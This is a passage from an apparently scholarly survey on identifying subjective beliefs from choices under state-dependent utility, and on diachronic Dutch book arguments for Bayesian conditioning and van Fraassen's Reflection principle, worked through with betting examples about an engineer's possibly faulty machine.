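| Posterior after an alarm | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Posterior after silence | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Price of a $1 ticket on a fault, before the alarm | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| Price of the same ticket after an alarm | 50 cents | 50 cents |

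With the rescaled pair, the ticket is worth 4/7 × 1/2 = 2/7 to her in the morning. Forty cents for certain is worth 0.4 × (4/7 × 1/2 + 3/7 × 1), which is also 2/7. After an alarm, the same calculation with 2/3 in place of 4/7 makes the ticket equivalent to 50 cents for certain.

Both pairs obey Bayes' rule with the same likelihoods. Karni proves that this holds for any two priors related by his transformation, and that updating each by Bayes' rule gives the same preferences after any observation. Karni and Schmeidler had already made the same point in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (1991). So even if the engineer's choices always change as conditioning requires, an observer can't tell from them whether her prior was 0.4 or 4/7.

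But he can tell when she fails to condition. If she pays 70 cents for the ticket after an alarm, her credence is 0.7 instead of 0.5 under the original pair, and 14/17 (about 0.82) instead of 2/3 under the rescaled pair. She has broken the rule either way, unless the alarm has also changed what a dollar is worth to her. If it has, her credence could still be 0.5, because a dollar might now be worth 7/3 times as much to her if the machine is faulty. Karni rules this out by calling a person Bayesian only if new information changes her probabilities and leaves her utilities alone.

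Elicitation methods that pay for truthful answers have the same problem. Tsakas points out that nearly all of them amount to offering a person a menu of acts. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the odds she reports are her real odds multiplied by the relative value of money in the two states. Suppose an engineer's credence that a machine is faulty is 4/7, which is odds of 4 to 3. If a dollar is worth half as much to her when the machine is faulty, she reports odds of 2 to 3, or a credence of 0.4. Matching to a known chance and the binarized rule also give 0.4.

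Ramsey's method has the same gap. He inferred a credence of 1/2 in heads from a person's indifference, but Baccelli (2019) notes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the same indifference fits a credence of 1/3 if everything is worth twice as much to the person after heads. Ramsey had to assume that heads doesn't change what things are worth to the person in this way.

Baccelli relays an example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, which suggests that the natural assumption that a dollar has the same value in every state is a convention. Two currencies trade one for one if a certain event happens, and otherwise a unit of the second buys two units of the first. A person is indifferent between staking a prize in the first currency on the event and staking it against the event. An observer who treats the first currency as having a constant value infers a credence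 of 1/2. If he treats the second as constant, he infers 1/3, because in that currency the person would need a prize twice as large on the event to match a prize against it.

### Preferences that nobody can act on

In 1983 Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking a person how she would rank acts if the states had probabilities that the observer stipulates. Her own credences then play no part, so her answers should show what each consequence is worth to her in each state. Baccelli notes that a single set of stipulated probabilities isn't enough to determine her credences. He focuses on a version by Karni and Schmeidler in which the person ranks lotteries over consequence-state pairs, such as "$1 and the machine is faulty".

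Suppose that the engineer doesn't care about the machine's condition if she gets no money, and that she is indifferent between "$1 and the machine is faulty" for certain and a lottery with an even chance of "$1 and the machine is working" or "$0 and the machine is working". A dollar is therefore worth half as much to her if the machine is faulty. In her ordinary bets, a dollar paid if the machine is faulty is worth 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 as much to her as a dollar paid if it is working. This ratio equals her odds on a fault times the relative value of a dollar when the machine is faulty, so her odds are (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and her credence in a fault is 4/7.

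The observer can also use the method to tell whether Mr Smith bets nothing on his wife's death because he thinks it impossible or because nothing would matter to him afterwards. In the second case, the method can't supply his probability that she will die.

The drawback is that nobody can offer the engineer this choice. The machine is certainly faulty in one option and certainly working in the other, and she can't choose which is true. Baccelli calls such preferences impossible choices. They are more remote than a choice she would make if she had different beliefs, because each option would require a different set of beliefs. An economist who accepts only observable choices as evidence can't use these preferences.

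### Acts that influence the states

The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze had already suggested in 1961 that real choices could reveal a person's credences if she has some influence over the states. Economists call such influence moral hazard and usually regard it as a nuisance. For example, an archer who stands to win $100 if he misses a target may miss on purpose, so his bets are weak evidence of his skill.

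Baccelli's later paper gives a simple explanation of why this can work. Suppose that the engineer can have the machine serviced, and that this would lower her credence in a fault from 0.4 to 0.2. The rescaling that turned 0.4 and 0.6 into 4/7 and 3/7 multiplied the probability of a fault by 10/7 and the probability of a working machine by 5/7. If these multipliers reflect only what a dollar is worth to her in each condition, they should also apply after servicing. But they turn 0.2 and 0.8 into 2/7 and 4/7, which add up to 6/7 instead of 1. Any acceptable multipliers a and b have to satisfy both

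0.4a + 0.6b = 1 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 1,

and the only solution is a = b = 1. The rescaled pair therefore no longer fits her choices. In general, the prior is unique if the person can bring about as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states.

Baccelli explicitly assumes that the value of a consequence may depend on the state but not on the act, and that influencing the states is no burden to the person. If servicing is a chore, an observer who prefers 4/7 can attribute the missing seventh to the chore. Mr Smith, in the waiting room, has no influence on the operation.

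### Karni's plans for observations

Karni's own theory, developed between 2007 and 2011, allows actions to have costs and uses evidence to separate these costs from beliefs. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni 2008), a person ranks plans. A plan specifies an action and a bet for each observation she might make and for the case in which she learns nothing new. The engineer might plan to service the machine and bet on a fault if the alarm sounds, and to do neither if it stays silent or there is no test.

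Three of Karni's seven axioms are familiar. The ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and it satisfies a weaker form of the sure-thing principle, under which branches that two plans share don't affect the choice between them. Under the fourth, independent betting preferences, the relative importance of sums of money in a given condition of the machine doesn't depend on the action or the observation. For example, suppose the machine is faulty. If going from $0 to $10 matters as much to the engineer as going from $10 to $25 after an alarm, the same should hold after silence, or if she has had the machine serviced.

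Belief consistency, the fifth axiom, connects prior and posterior. Under this axiom, information the engineer can't use shouldn't change how she values a bet. Given two bets combined with the same action, she should be indifferent between them when she learns nothing if and only if she is indifferent when she will learn something but has to hold the same bet whatever she learns.

The remaining axioms concern constant-utility bets, whose payments exactly make up for the effect of the machine's condition on her. If a dollar is worth half as much to her when the machine is faulty, a bet that pays $20 if it is faulty and $10 if it is working is a constant-utility bet. While she holds it, she has no stake in the machine's condition, so servicing matters to her only as a chore and is no more attractive after an alarm than after silence. If she instead gets $10 in either condition, she would rather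 have a working machine, and servicing becomes more attractive after an alarm because the fault it prevents is more probable. An observer can therefore find the constant-utility bets by looking for those under which her attitude to servicing doesn't vary with the observation. If a bet that pays $10 in either condition is one of them, a dollar has the same value to her in both, which Savage had to assume but Karni's theory makes testable.

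Karni proves that, if there are enough constant-utility bets, the seven axioms hold exactly when the person values a plan by

Σₓ μ(x) [Σ_θ π(θ|x, a) u(b(θ), θ) + v(a)].

Here x is an observation, μ(x) is its probability, θ is a condition of the machine, and a and b are the action and the bet that the plan specifies for x. The term v(a) is the direct gain or loss from the action. Each action has one joint probability distribution over observations and conditions. Its conditional probabilities π(θ|x, a) are the posteriors, and its marginal over conditions is the prior. For example, if the engineer's real credence is 4/7, she assigns probability 9/14 to an alarm, and her posteriors of 2/3 after an alarm and 2/5 after no alarm average to 9/14 × 2/3 + 5/14 × 2/5 = 4/7.

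This uniqueness still depends on actions changing the probabilities of the conditions. For every way of rescaling the probabilities, there has to be some observation after which the average rescaling factor differs between two actions, and it can't differ without that influence. Karni's theory helps with medical treatment, maintenance and insurance, but the observer can't use it to find out what Mr Smith believes.

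The engineer also ranks the plans in the morning, before the alarm. Her choices after the alarm reveal the posterior of 2/3 only if her preferences then match the branch of the plan she preferred in the morning. Karni states this condition, dynamic consistency, separately from his axioms. Paolo Ghirardato's theorem uses it to derive conditioning itself.

### An insurer with the wrong prior

Karni argues that attributing the wrong prior to someone can cause practical problems. In his example, an insurer knows a customer's preferences perfectly and updates by Bayes' rule on new information, but attributes the wrong prior to her. As a result, he offers her a policy that she accepts but that gives her too little reason to take care. *On Optimal Insurance in the Presence of Moral Hazard* (Karni 2008) discusses the example at length.

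This can happen with the engineer's machine. Suppose her real credence in a fault is 0.4 without servicing and 0.2 with it, and a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not there is a fault. The insurer uses the rescaled pair. To fit her choices about servicing, he has to multiply the value of what she receives by 1.4 if she doesn't have the machine serviced and by 1.2 if she does, as if servicing made everything a little less enjoyable. With these multipliers his errors cancel out, and he predicts every choice she makes.

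Then the alarm sounds. Her credence in a fault rises to 0.5, or to 0.25 if the machine is serviced. The insurer updates correctly from his own prior. The multipliers that would cancel his errors are now 1.5 and 1.25, but he still uses 1.4 and 1.2. He considers a policy that would leave her with $1,500 if the machine is working and $1,400 if it is faulty. Servicing is as unpleasant to her as losing $60.

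| After the alarm | Leave the machine | Service it |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the engineer | 1,450 | 1,475 − 60 = 1,415 |
| Value according to the insurer | 1,450 × 1.4/1.5 ≈ 1,353 | 1,475 × 1.2/1.25 − 60 = 1,356 |

The insurer expects her to have the machine serviced, but she leaves it alone. If he had used the right prior, he would have seen that servicing is worth the trouble to her only if she bears at least $240 of the loss herself.

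### Is a prior that fits the choices good enough?

Savage's defenders can reply that an observer who only wants to predict choices doesn't need to know which prior is the real one. This is right for a fixed set of acts, since all the pairs of probability and utility that fit the person's preferences give the same predictions. Some theorists go further and don't separate probability from utility at all. They use only the product of the two for each consequence in each state, which is enough to predict many kinds of economic behaviour.

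In 1991, Karni and Schmeidler took a similar attitude in finance. They wanted to keep Kenneth Arrow's result that a risk-averse investor will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return exceeds a safe asset's. The result requires a definite prior, so they chose the one under which a first extra dollar is worth the same in every state. They didn't claim that this prior was the investor's belief, and it can change when she becomes richer.

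The insurer's mistake shows one limit of this reply, because his prior fitted all the engineer's choices until she received new evidence. The reply has other limits when an observer wants to use the credence for something else. Tsakas describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, her credence in his recovery is 0.9. If it is worth three times as much to her when he is well, her credence is 0.75. Either figure predicts which insurance she will buy, but the two may lead to different predictions about whether she will book a holiday for next summer.

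For Baccelli, identifying beliefs is a goal in its own right. He supposes that Mr Smith is himself a surgeon, and that Mrs Smith wants his opinion before she agrees to the operation. She has no use for a number that mixes his medical judgement with what his life would be like without her. Baccelli concludes that bets alone don't reveal beliefs when the person can't influence the events. He thinks economists must therefore either accept evidence beyond choices or give up on identifying beliefs, and that they can't give up because many of their results depend on what people believe.

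His 2019 paper qualifies this conclusion. Someone who judges each act by whichever of several priors is worst for it also uses different probabilities for different acts, so her choices can sometimes reveal her set of priors even if she has no influence. But the theory of conditioning mainly concerns people who maximise expected utility with a single prior, and for them Baccelli still finds the problem unsolvable without influence.

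Tsakas's answer is to keep ordinary bets and add a question, which he calls a proxy. Suppose that the paralysed man may have received a new drug in a trial, and that his wife knows only that he had a 50% chance of getting it. From her bets, an observer learns that she thinks the probability that he got the drug is 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. Each bet pays out in only one state of his health, so it doesn't matter how much money is worth to her in the other. Weighted by her credences in the two states, these probabilities must average to 50%, so her overall credence in his recovery is 0.25. Her credence in his recovery without the drug, which the observer wanted to know, is therefore 0.1.

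The alarm can serve as a proxy for the engineer's machine. Cancellable bets reveal that she assigns probability 0.75 to an alarm if the machine is faulty and 0.5 if it is working. If reliable records that she accepts show that the alarm sounds on 60% of days, her prior for a fault is 0.4. If they show 9 days in 14, or about 64%, it is 4/7. The observer has to take the frequency from the records, because her bets on the alarm would again depend on what money is worth to her when the machine is faulty. He also has to assume that she agrees with the records, and that once she knows the machine's condition she doesn't care whether the alarm sounded. He can't confirm either assumption from her choices, though both are easier to believe than that she has no stake in whether her machine is faulty. The method is also sensitive to error here, since a difference of four percentage points in the frequency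 of alarms changes her prior by seventeen points.

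## Lewis's betting argument for conditioning, from 1972, and its critics

Suppose the engineer's credence in a fault really is 0.4 in the morning, every dollar is worth the same to her, and she hears the alarm and stays at 0.4. As Hacking noted, the laws of probability give no grounds for criticising her. Skyrms reports in *Coherence* that Hacking called the rule of conditioning the "dynamic assumption of personalism" and held that no argument from coherent betting could support it. In 1978 the philosopher Henry Kyburg described this as the really serious problem for the subjective theory. People care about the theory because of what it offers on learning from evidence, but under its axioms a person's past beliefs have no bearing on whether her present beliefs are rational.

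The philosopher David Lewis had already written out a betting argument for the rule in 1972, as a course handout. In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis (1999) recalls that he thought the argument was well known but could not find it in print, although Hilary Putnam had alluded to it, so he reconstructed it. He showed the handout to Paul Teller, who published the argument in *Conditionalization and observation* (Teller 1973) and credited it entirely to Lewis. Lewis did not publish the handout himself until 1999.

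### Tickets before and after the alarm

A bookmaker who knows that the engineer will stay at 0.4 after an alarm can proceed as follows.

1. In the morning he sells her a ticket that pays $1 if the machine is faulty and the alarm sounds, and another that pays 50 cents if the alarm stays silent. At her credences these are worth 30 cents and 20 cents, so she pays 50 cents in total.
2. He waits until they both know whether the alarm has sounded.
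3. If it has, he buys from her a ticket that pays $1 if the machine is faulty. Her credence is still 0.4, so she sells it for 40 cents.

After an alarm, any dollar she collects on her morning ticket goes back to the bookmaker. She has paid 50 cents and received 40, so she loses 10 cents whatever the machine's condition. After silence, she gets her 50 cents back and breaks even. Lewis stopped here because he thought it bad enough to face a risk of loss with no chance of gain. The bookmaker can make the loss certain by also selling her, in the morning, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the alarm sounds. Her credence in an alarm is 0.6, so she pays 6 cents for it.

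| | Faulty, alarm | Working, alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two morning tickets, bought for $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| Ticket on a fault, sold after an alarm for $0.40 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | no sale |
| Ticket for $0.10 if alarm, bought for $0.06 | +$0.04 | +$0.04 | −$0.06 |
| Total | −$0.06 | −$0.06 | −$0.06 |

If she would move to 0.7 instead, the bookmaker reverses every trade. He buys the two tickets from her in the morning for 50 cents and, if the alarm sounds, sells her a ticket on a fault for 70 cents. She then loses 20 cents after an alarm. He also sells her, for 12 cents, a side ticket that pays 20 cents if the alarm sounds, so she loses 12 cents whether or not it does.

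The bookmaker knows her prices and how she updates, but he knows no more about the machine than she does. Lewis used this limit on the bookmaker's knowledge to explain why she should condition on exactly what she has learned. Suppose the bookmaker can also feel that a bearing is hot, which would greatly raise her credence in a fault if she knew it. He can then profit by buying her ticket on a fault for 50 cents after an alarm, even though she has conditioned correctly on everything she knows. In Lewis's view this does not count against her, because the bookmaker is using knowledge that she lacks. He also cannot exploit a proposition that cuts across her evidence, such as a fault. The machine can be faulty with or without an alarm, and her credences differ in the two cases, so he has no single later price to plan around.

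### One ticket at two prices

The argument would be worthless if a bookmaker could also guarantee a loss for people who condition. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that this is impossible. Suppose the engineer conditions, and after an alarm accepts a bet that she expects to at least break even on. Her credences after the alarm are the ones she had in the morning given an alarm, so in the morning, too, she would have expected to at least break even on a bet that she gets only if the alarm sounds. She also expects to at least break even on the bets she accepts in the morning. All the bets together therefore have an expected value of zero or more at her morning credences, so they can't lose in every state. The proof requires that the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap, and J. Dmitri Gallow has shown that people who condition can face a sure loss when the pieces overlap.

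Lewis thought that anyone open to such a strategy, as the engineer is, has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction", and that this is irrational whether or not she loses any money. She may never lose any, since there are few such bookmakers around and she can refuse to deal with them.

Her numbers illustrate his point. In the morning, a ticket that pays $1 if the machine is faulty and the alarm sounds is worth 30 cents to her. Her way of updating commits her to selling that ticket for 40 cents once the alarm has sounded, but in the morning, 40 cents to be received if the alarm sounds is worth only 0.6 × 40 = 24 cents to her. The 6-cent difference is the bookmaker's profit. Skyrms similarly describes the fault as a commitment to two betting ratios for one conditional bet. He traces the idea to Ramsey, who had said that a person with incoherent credences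 would choose differently depending on how someone described the options.

Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1989), in *Against Conditionalization*, reject nearly every step from credences to bets. Even a cold-blooded person who cares only about money will want some return on money tied up in a bet until it is settled, so the prices she would pay for a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain should add up to less than a dollar. She loses for certain only if she accepts all the bets in the package, and she can see by logic alone, whatever her credences are, that she should refuse a package that loses in every state. If she were forced to post odds and take all comers, coherent odds would insure her against the worst case. But odds posted as insurance needn't match what she believes, and they think that always guarding against a malicious bookmaker is closer to paranoia than to rationality. They conclude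 that conditioning is at most one reasonable way of updating among several.

Skyrms replies that complaints of this kind concern the bookmaker, who is only a dramatic device. If the payments are in units of utility instead of cash, interest and the declining value of money no longer matter, and a critic has to object to the axioms of preference themselves. This seems right about the interest and the paranoia, but it is less convincing against the critics' suggestion that a person's credence may be an interval. Someone who would buy a ticket on a fault at 30 cents and sell it only at 40 has no single price for both buying and selling, and Lewis assumed that there always is one.

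### People without a plan

Even if credences and prices match, the bookmaker has to decide in the morning whether to sell tickets or buy them. If he sells because he expects the engineer to stay at 0.4, and she moves to 0.7 instead, he has sold for 50 cents a ticket that costs him 70 cents to buy back. D. Kaplan, a Princeton student, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman raised this problem with Lewis in 1972. If the bookmaker knows how she will respond and she doesn't, he is again exploiting superior knowledge.

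Lewis granted the point and replied that a person who can't tell in advance how a given experience would change her beliefs is irrational in a different way. Van Fraassen pressed the objection again in 1989. The betting argument counts against someone who has settled on a rule other than conditioning, but the bookmaker can't exploit someone who has no rule and makes up her mind when the evidence arrives. Lewis was writing about what he called a superhuman subject, and it may be reasonable to expect such a subject to foresee all its own responses. For anyone else his reply looks weak, because the betting argument can't show that a person without a rule is irrational, and Lewis gives no other reason to think so.

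The bookmaker can manage without a firm rule if the engineer has a definite credence about how she will respond. Suppose she thinks that if the alarm sounds, her credence in a fault will stay at 0.4 with probability 0.9, and that whether it does has nothing to do with whether the machine is faulty. Her credence in "the alarm sounds and I stay at 0.4" is then 0.54. The bookmaker uses the same strategy with this longer proposition in place of "the alarm sounds". He sells her a ticket that pays $1 if the machine is faulty and the longer proposition is true (for 27 cents), a ticket that pays 50 cents if the longer proposition is false (for 23 cents), and a side ticket that pays 10 cents if it is true (for 5.4 cents). If the alarm sounds and she stays at 0.4, he buys back the ticket on a fault for 40 cents. She loses 5.4 cents whatever happens, even though she never had a plan.

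### Reflection

In 1984 van Fraassen turned this into a general principle, which he called Reflection. The statistician Michael Goldstein had defended a similar principle a year earlier. Reflection requires that a person's credence in a proposition, given that she will later have credence *r* in it, be *r*. The engineer satisfies it if she is sure that she will condition, because a later credence of 0.5 in a fault would mean the alarm had sounded, and her credence in a fault given an alarm is 0.5. If she expects to be at 0.4 after an alarm and at 0.25 after silence, she violates it, because her credence in a fault given that she will be at 0.4 is still 0.5. Van Fraassen showed that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss to anyone who violates Reflection, and concluded that rational people satisfy it.

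Most philosophers who have considered the principle think this conclusion is false. William Talbott's counterexample is a woman who had spaghetti for dinner last night. She eats it about one day in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten last night's dinner, so she expects her credence then that she had spaghetti on that date to be 0.1. Her credence today is 0.99, and it should still be 0.99 on the supposition that it will be 0.1 in a year. But the bookmaker's strategy works on her without any refinements. He charges her 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she had spaghetti that night, and he buys it back a year later for 10 cents.

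David Christensen describes a case that, unlike forgetting, involves no loss of information. A man has just taken a drug, LSQ, whose only effect will be to make him believe in an hour that he can fly. Reflection requires him to be confident already that he will be able to fly.

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, adds a case in which Reflection would make a person take a drug. A bookmaker offers a bet on a coin toss that pays $1 for a correct call and costs $2 for a wrong one. Someone with a credence of 1/2 in heads expects to lose 50 cents by betting, so she declines. She could take a harmless drug that would make her certain of heads or certain of tails, which she considers equally likely. If she satisfies Reflection, she must now believe that whatever the drug makes her certain of will be true. She should therefore expect to win $1 by taking the drug and betting, even though she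 would in fact be choosing heads or tails at random.

Van Fraassen defended Reflection by comparing a credence to a promise. A person who says she might not marry someone even if she promised to undermines her own integrity, and he thought that a person who won't stand behind her future credences does the same. Maher replied that someone who violates Reflection doesn't expect to break any commitment, because she will act on the new credence when she has it. She is more like a person who says now that it would be foolish of her to promise to marry someone, which doesn't undermine her integrity.

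### Two people who disagree

If the spaghetti eater is rational even though a bookmaker can take 89 cents from her, it isn't clear why losing 6 cents should show that the engineer is irrational. Christensen answers that bets made at different times don't reveal an inconsistency the way bets made at one time do. He compares a person at two times with two people who disagree. Suppose that a wife has credence 0.5 in rain and her husband 0.4. A bookmaker can sell her a $1 ticket on rain for 50 cents and buy the same ticket from him for 40, so the couple is certain to lose 10 cents. Nobody takes this to show that either of them is irrational, or that married people ought to have the same credences.

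The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this comparison would also excuse a person who plans not to condition. Perhaps Christensen should excuse an engineer who just finds herself at 0.4 in the afternoon. It is harder to excuse one who decides in the morning that she will stay at 0.4 after an alarm. She has her credence of 0.5 given an alarm and her plan to use 0.4 at the same time, so the conflict is within one person at one time.

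In 2009 R. A. Briggs tried to draw the line differently. Bets against someone whose plan departs from conditioning lose her money in every possible world, whereas bets against someone who violates Reflection lose her money only in worlds where she has her actual credences. Briggs takes the second kind of loss as a sign of self-doubt, not incoherence. Anna Mahtani found cases of mere self-doubt that Briggs's test counts as incoherent. She proposed that a real Dutch book should lose money under every interpretation of the sentences the bets are about. Under her test, it remains unsettled whether conditioning has a Dutch book argument. Joel Pust replied that, on a better account of logical form, Mahtani's test would also condemn violations of Reflection. Simon Huttegger accepts that all these sure losses show a departure from an ideal, but adds that departing from it may be the best a person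 can do in bad circumstances, such as those of the man who has just taken LSQ.

### Expecting a change and choosing it

Maher thinks that a person who violates Reflection doesn't face a sure loss, because she can foresee the second bet. In his example, someone is sure she can't drive safely after ten drinks, knows that after ten drinks she would be sure she could, and thinks there is an even chance she will have them tonight. The bookmaker offers her these bets, with payments in units of utility.

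| | Ten drinks, can drive safely | Ten drinks, can't drive safely | Doesn't have ten drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet offered now | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| Bet offered after ten drinks | +1 | −3 | not offered |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Taken alone, the bet offered now has an expected value of ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. But she knows that if she gets drunk, the bookmaker will offer her the other bet and she will take it, so the bet offered now is really worth −1 to her, and she refuses it. Maher compares it with a bet on the weather at fair odds when the government taxes winnings and gives nothing back for losses, so that the odds she would really be getting are not the fair ones on offer. Isaac Levi had made the same point in 1987.

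She might be unsure whether the bookmaker will come back. If she thinks the chance that he will is below one in three, the bet offered now has a positive expected value and she should take it. As she sees it, she will gain 2 units if she has the ten drinks and he stays away, and otherwise she will lose 1. The bookmaker can guarantee her loss by coming back, but Maher doesn't think this makes her irrational, just as it isn't irrational to go for a walk even though a neighbour could shoot someone who walks past his house.

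The engineer can refuse in the same way. If she knows that after an alarm she will sell the bookmaker for 40 cents a ticket that she now thinks will be worth 50, she won't buy the morning tickets. So it is hard to maintain that people who don't condition will lose money to a clever opponent. Maher still distinguishes expecting a change of credence from choosing it. The drinker can reasonably expect to become sure that she can drive. But if a person can decide how her credences will respond, and she picks a response that violates Reflection, she is choosing to make later decisions that she already regards as worse. Maher concludes that under suitable conditions it is irrational to implement such a change, and that rationality requires conditioning under those conditions but not universally. For example, if somebody offered the engineer $1,000 to stay at 0.4 whatever she heard, the money might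 more than make up for the worse decisions.

Maher also uses Reflection to say which changes of credence a person regards as learning. Someone who thinks that Persi can make a coin land as he wishes, and will truthfully say how it will land, can learn the outcome by asking him. Someone who thinks that Persi has no idea, but talks so well that she would believe him anyway, does not satisfy Reflection and doesn't expect to learn anything from him, although she would end up just as certain. If a benevolent genie were going to make the coin land as the drug had made her believe, taking the drug would be a way of learning the outcome. On this account, the engineer who would move to 0.4 after an alarm does not, in the morning, regard that move as learning.

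### What the bookmaker has to know

Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, finds a different gap in the argument for Reflection. Suppose that the man in Christensen's story thinks his pill is equally likely to be LSQ or a dummy, and is sure that he can't fly in either case. The bookmaker sells him, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if he becomes certain that he can fly. The man also gives the bookmaker, for free, a ticket that pays $1 if the man becomes certain that he can fly and really can. If the man does become certain, the bookmaker sells him, for $1, a ticket that pays $1 if he can fly. The man loses 50 cents overall whichever pill he took.

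This works only if the bookmaker can tell whether the man has become certain. If the drug has worked and the bookmaker fails to notice, he doesn't offer the last ticket, and the man gains 50 cents. People often misjudge each other's credences, so Rescorla says that the possible outcomes should include this one and that the loss is therefore not sure.

Van Fraassen could answer that the man knows his own credences, and that it is only fair for the bookmaker to know as much as his customer. Rescorla denies that people have infallible knowledge of their own credences either. A defence lawyer who is confident that his client is guilty may convince himself that he lacks that confidence. Some philosophers have argued that such mistakes are irrational, because a person who is certain that her credence is 0.6 when it is 0.5 will accept a bet about her credence that she is sure to lose. Rescorla,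 following Sherrilyn Roush, replies that she is sure to lose only in the sense that someone betting on heads is sure to lose when, unknown to her, the coin has already landed tails.

In Lewis's strategy, by contrast, the bookmaker makes the second trade when the alarm sounds, offering to buy the ticket at 40 cents. The engineer accepts if she has followed her rule, whether or not either of them knows her credence. Rescorla proves that a person who obeys the laws of probability and conditions faces no sure loss even if she violates Reflection, and that someone who follows another rule does face one. He leaves open whether this is enough to justify conditioning, but it shows that the argument for conditioning is not also an argument for Reflection. Someone who, like Lewis, regards the loss as only a sign of conflicting opinions may find this less persuasive, since the man's present opinions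 conflict with those he will have under the drug even if the bookmaker can't tell what he thinks.

### Certain of something false

Lewis assumed that his subject never mistakes the evidence. But the engineer might become certain that the alarm sounded when she had heard a lorry reversing outside. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, credits Rescorla with noticing that all the standard arguments for conditioning, including those from expected value and accuracy, assume that whatever a person becomes certain of is true. Without that assumption, Lewis's strategy can fail. If the engineer wrongly thinks she heard an alarm and sells a ticket on a fault for 40 cents, her morning ticket does not cancel it, and she makes a net gain if the machine is working.

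Rescorla repaired the argument with bets that a person would accept no matter what she had become certain of. For the engineer, the bets could look like this.

- In the morning, she buys for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the machine is faulty, with a refund if the alarm stays silent. She also buys, for 6 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the alarm sounds.
- In the afternoon, the bookmaker asks to buy the same refundable ticket from her for 40 cents, and gives her 1 cent for her trouble.

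If she is certain that the alarm sounded and has stayed at 0.4, then 40 cents is a fair price and the extra cent makes the sale worthwhile. If she is certain that it stayed silent, she expects to hand the 40 cents back and keep the extra cent. She accepts in either case. If the alarm did sound, she loses 10 cents on the refundable tickets, gains 4 on the other ticket and keeps the extra cent, so she is 5 cents down. If it stayed silent, she gets her refund, hands back the 40 cents, and is again 5 cents down. Her loss is the same whatever she believed about the alarm in the afternoon.

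Pettigrew derives this from a more general result. His principle, a relative of Reflection, is that a person's prior must be a weighted average of the posteriors she might have at the later time, with the same weights for every proposition. If it isn't, some package of bets is worth more than a certain sum according to her prior and less than a smaller sum according to every possible posterior. The bookmaker sells her the package now at the higher price, buys it back later at the lower one, and keeps the difference. If the prior is such an average, no strategy of this kind can guarantee her a loss.

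Conditioning follows when each possible posterior gives credence 1 to a different, incompatible piece of evidence. The engineer's credence in an alarm is 1 after an alarm and 0 after silence, so the weight of the alarm posterior in the average must be her prior for an alarm, 0.6. Her prior for "faulty and alarm", 0.30, must equal 0.6 times her posterior for a fault after an alarm, so that posterior must be 0.5. If she instead plans to move to 0.6 after an alarm and 0.1 after silence, she satisfies the weaker requirement that her credence in a fault average out to 0.4. But her planned credences in "faulty and alarm" average out to 0.36 instead of 0.30, so the bookmaker can exploit her.

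The theorem also bears on the dispute between Lewis and van Fraassen about people who have no rule. Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether an alarm would take her to 0.4 or to 0.6. Her prior is an average of the possible results (with weights of 0.3 for each of these and 0.4 for silence), so she isn't open to a sure loss, although she is certain that she won't condition if the alarm sounds. If she doesn't know whether she would go to 0.4 or to 0.45, she is open to a sure loss, because the bookmaker can count on buying a ticket on a fault from her for 45 cents. A person can therefore be quite uncertain how she will react without being open to a sure loss, as long as her possible reactions don't all depart from conditioning in the same direction.

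Like van Fraassen's argument, however, the theorem applies to the woman who will forget her spaghetti, since her only possible later credence is 0.1, so her possible later credences can't average 0.99. But she hasn't violated the plan version of conditioning, since she doesn't plan to forget.

### Sentences with "if"

The engineer's evidence and hypotheses are plain statements of fact, and the betting argument may depend on this. McNamara and Zhang, in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, discuss a fair die that somebody has rolled out of sight. Most people will have credence 1/2 that it landed on an even number, and credence 1/3 that if it landed on a low number (1, 2 or 3), it landed on 2. On learning that the number is even, they become certain that if it is low, it is 2. Conditioning can't produce this change, because learning something that had credence 1/2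 can at most double their credence in the conditional sentence, from 1/3 to 2/3.

A bookmaker seems able to exploit this. For $11, he sells them a bet on "even" that pays $25. For $10, he buys from them a bet on "even, and if it is low, it is 2" that pays $30. If the number is even, he then sells them, for $25, a bet on "if it is low, it is 2" that pays $30, which they think they can't lose. They lose $1 overall in every case.

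McNamara and Zhang think the argument contains a hidden assumption. The total of −$1 includes a case in which the number is even and the bet on the conditional loses. But the bookmaker offers that bet only if the number is even, and people can be sure beforehand that if the number is even, then if it is low, it is 2. So from their point of view, a plan to buy the bet when he offers it can't lose. Lewis had assumed that planning to bet on something if A turns out to be true is equivalent to making a bet on it that is conditional on A, but the two are not equivalent here.

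They replace conditioning with a rule they call conditional conditionalization, under which a person who learns A should set her new credence in B to her old credence, given A, in "if A, then B". They prove that a person who values betting plans in the corresponding way, and whose credences are coherent at each time, avoids a sure loss over time if and only if she follows this rule. When A and B are ordinary factual sentences, most theories of conditionals make this rule agree with conditioning, so the engineer should still move to 0.5. The result depends on treating conditionals as things people can bet on, and it isn't obvious how anybody would settle a bet on "if it is low, it is 2" when the die shows 4.

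### In the afternoon

Suppose the engineer plans in the morning to condition, hears the alarm in the afternoon, learns nothing else, and finds that her credence is 0.7. A bookmaker who knew only her plan would have had no strategy against her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that Lewis's argument supports only the claim that a person shouldn't commit herself in advance to a rule other than conditioning, and supports even that only when her possible evidence forms a partition.

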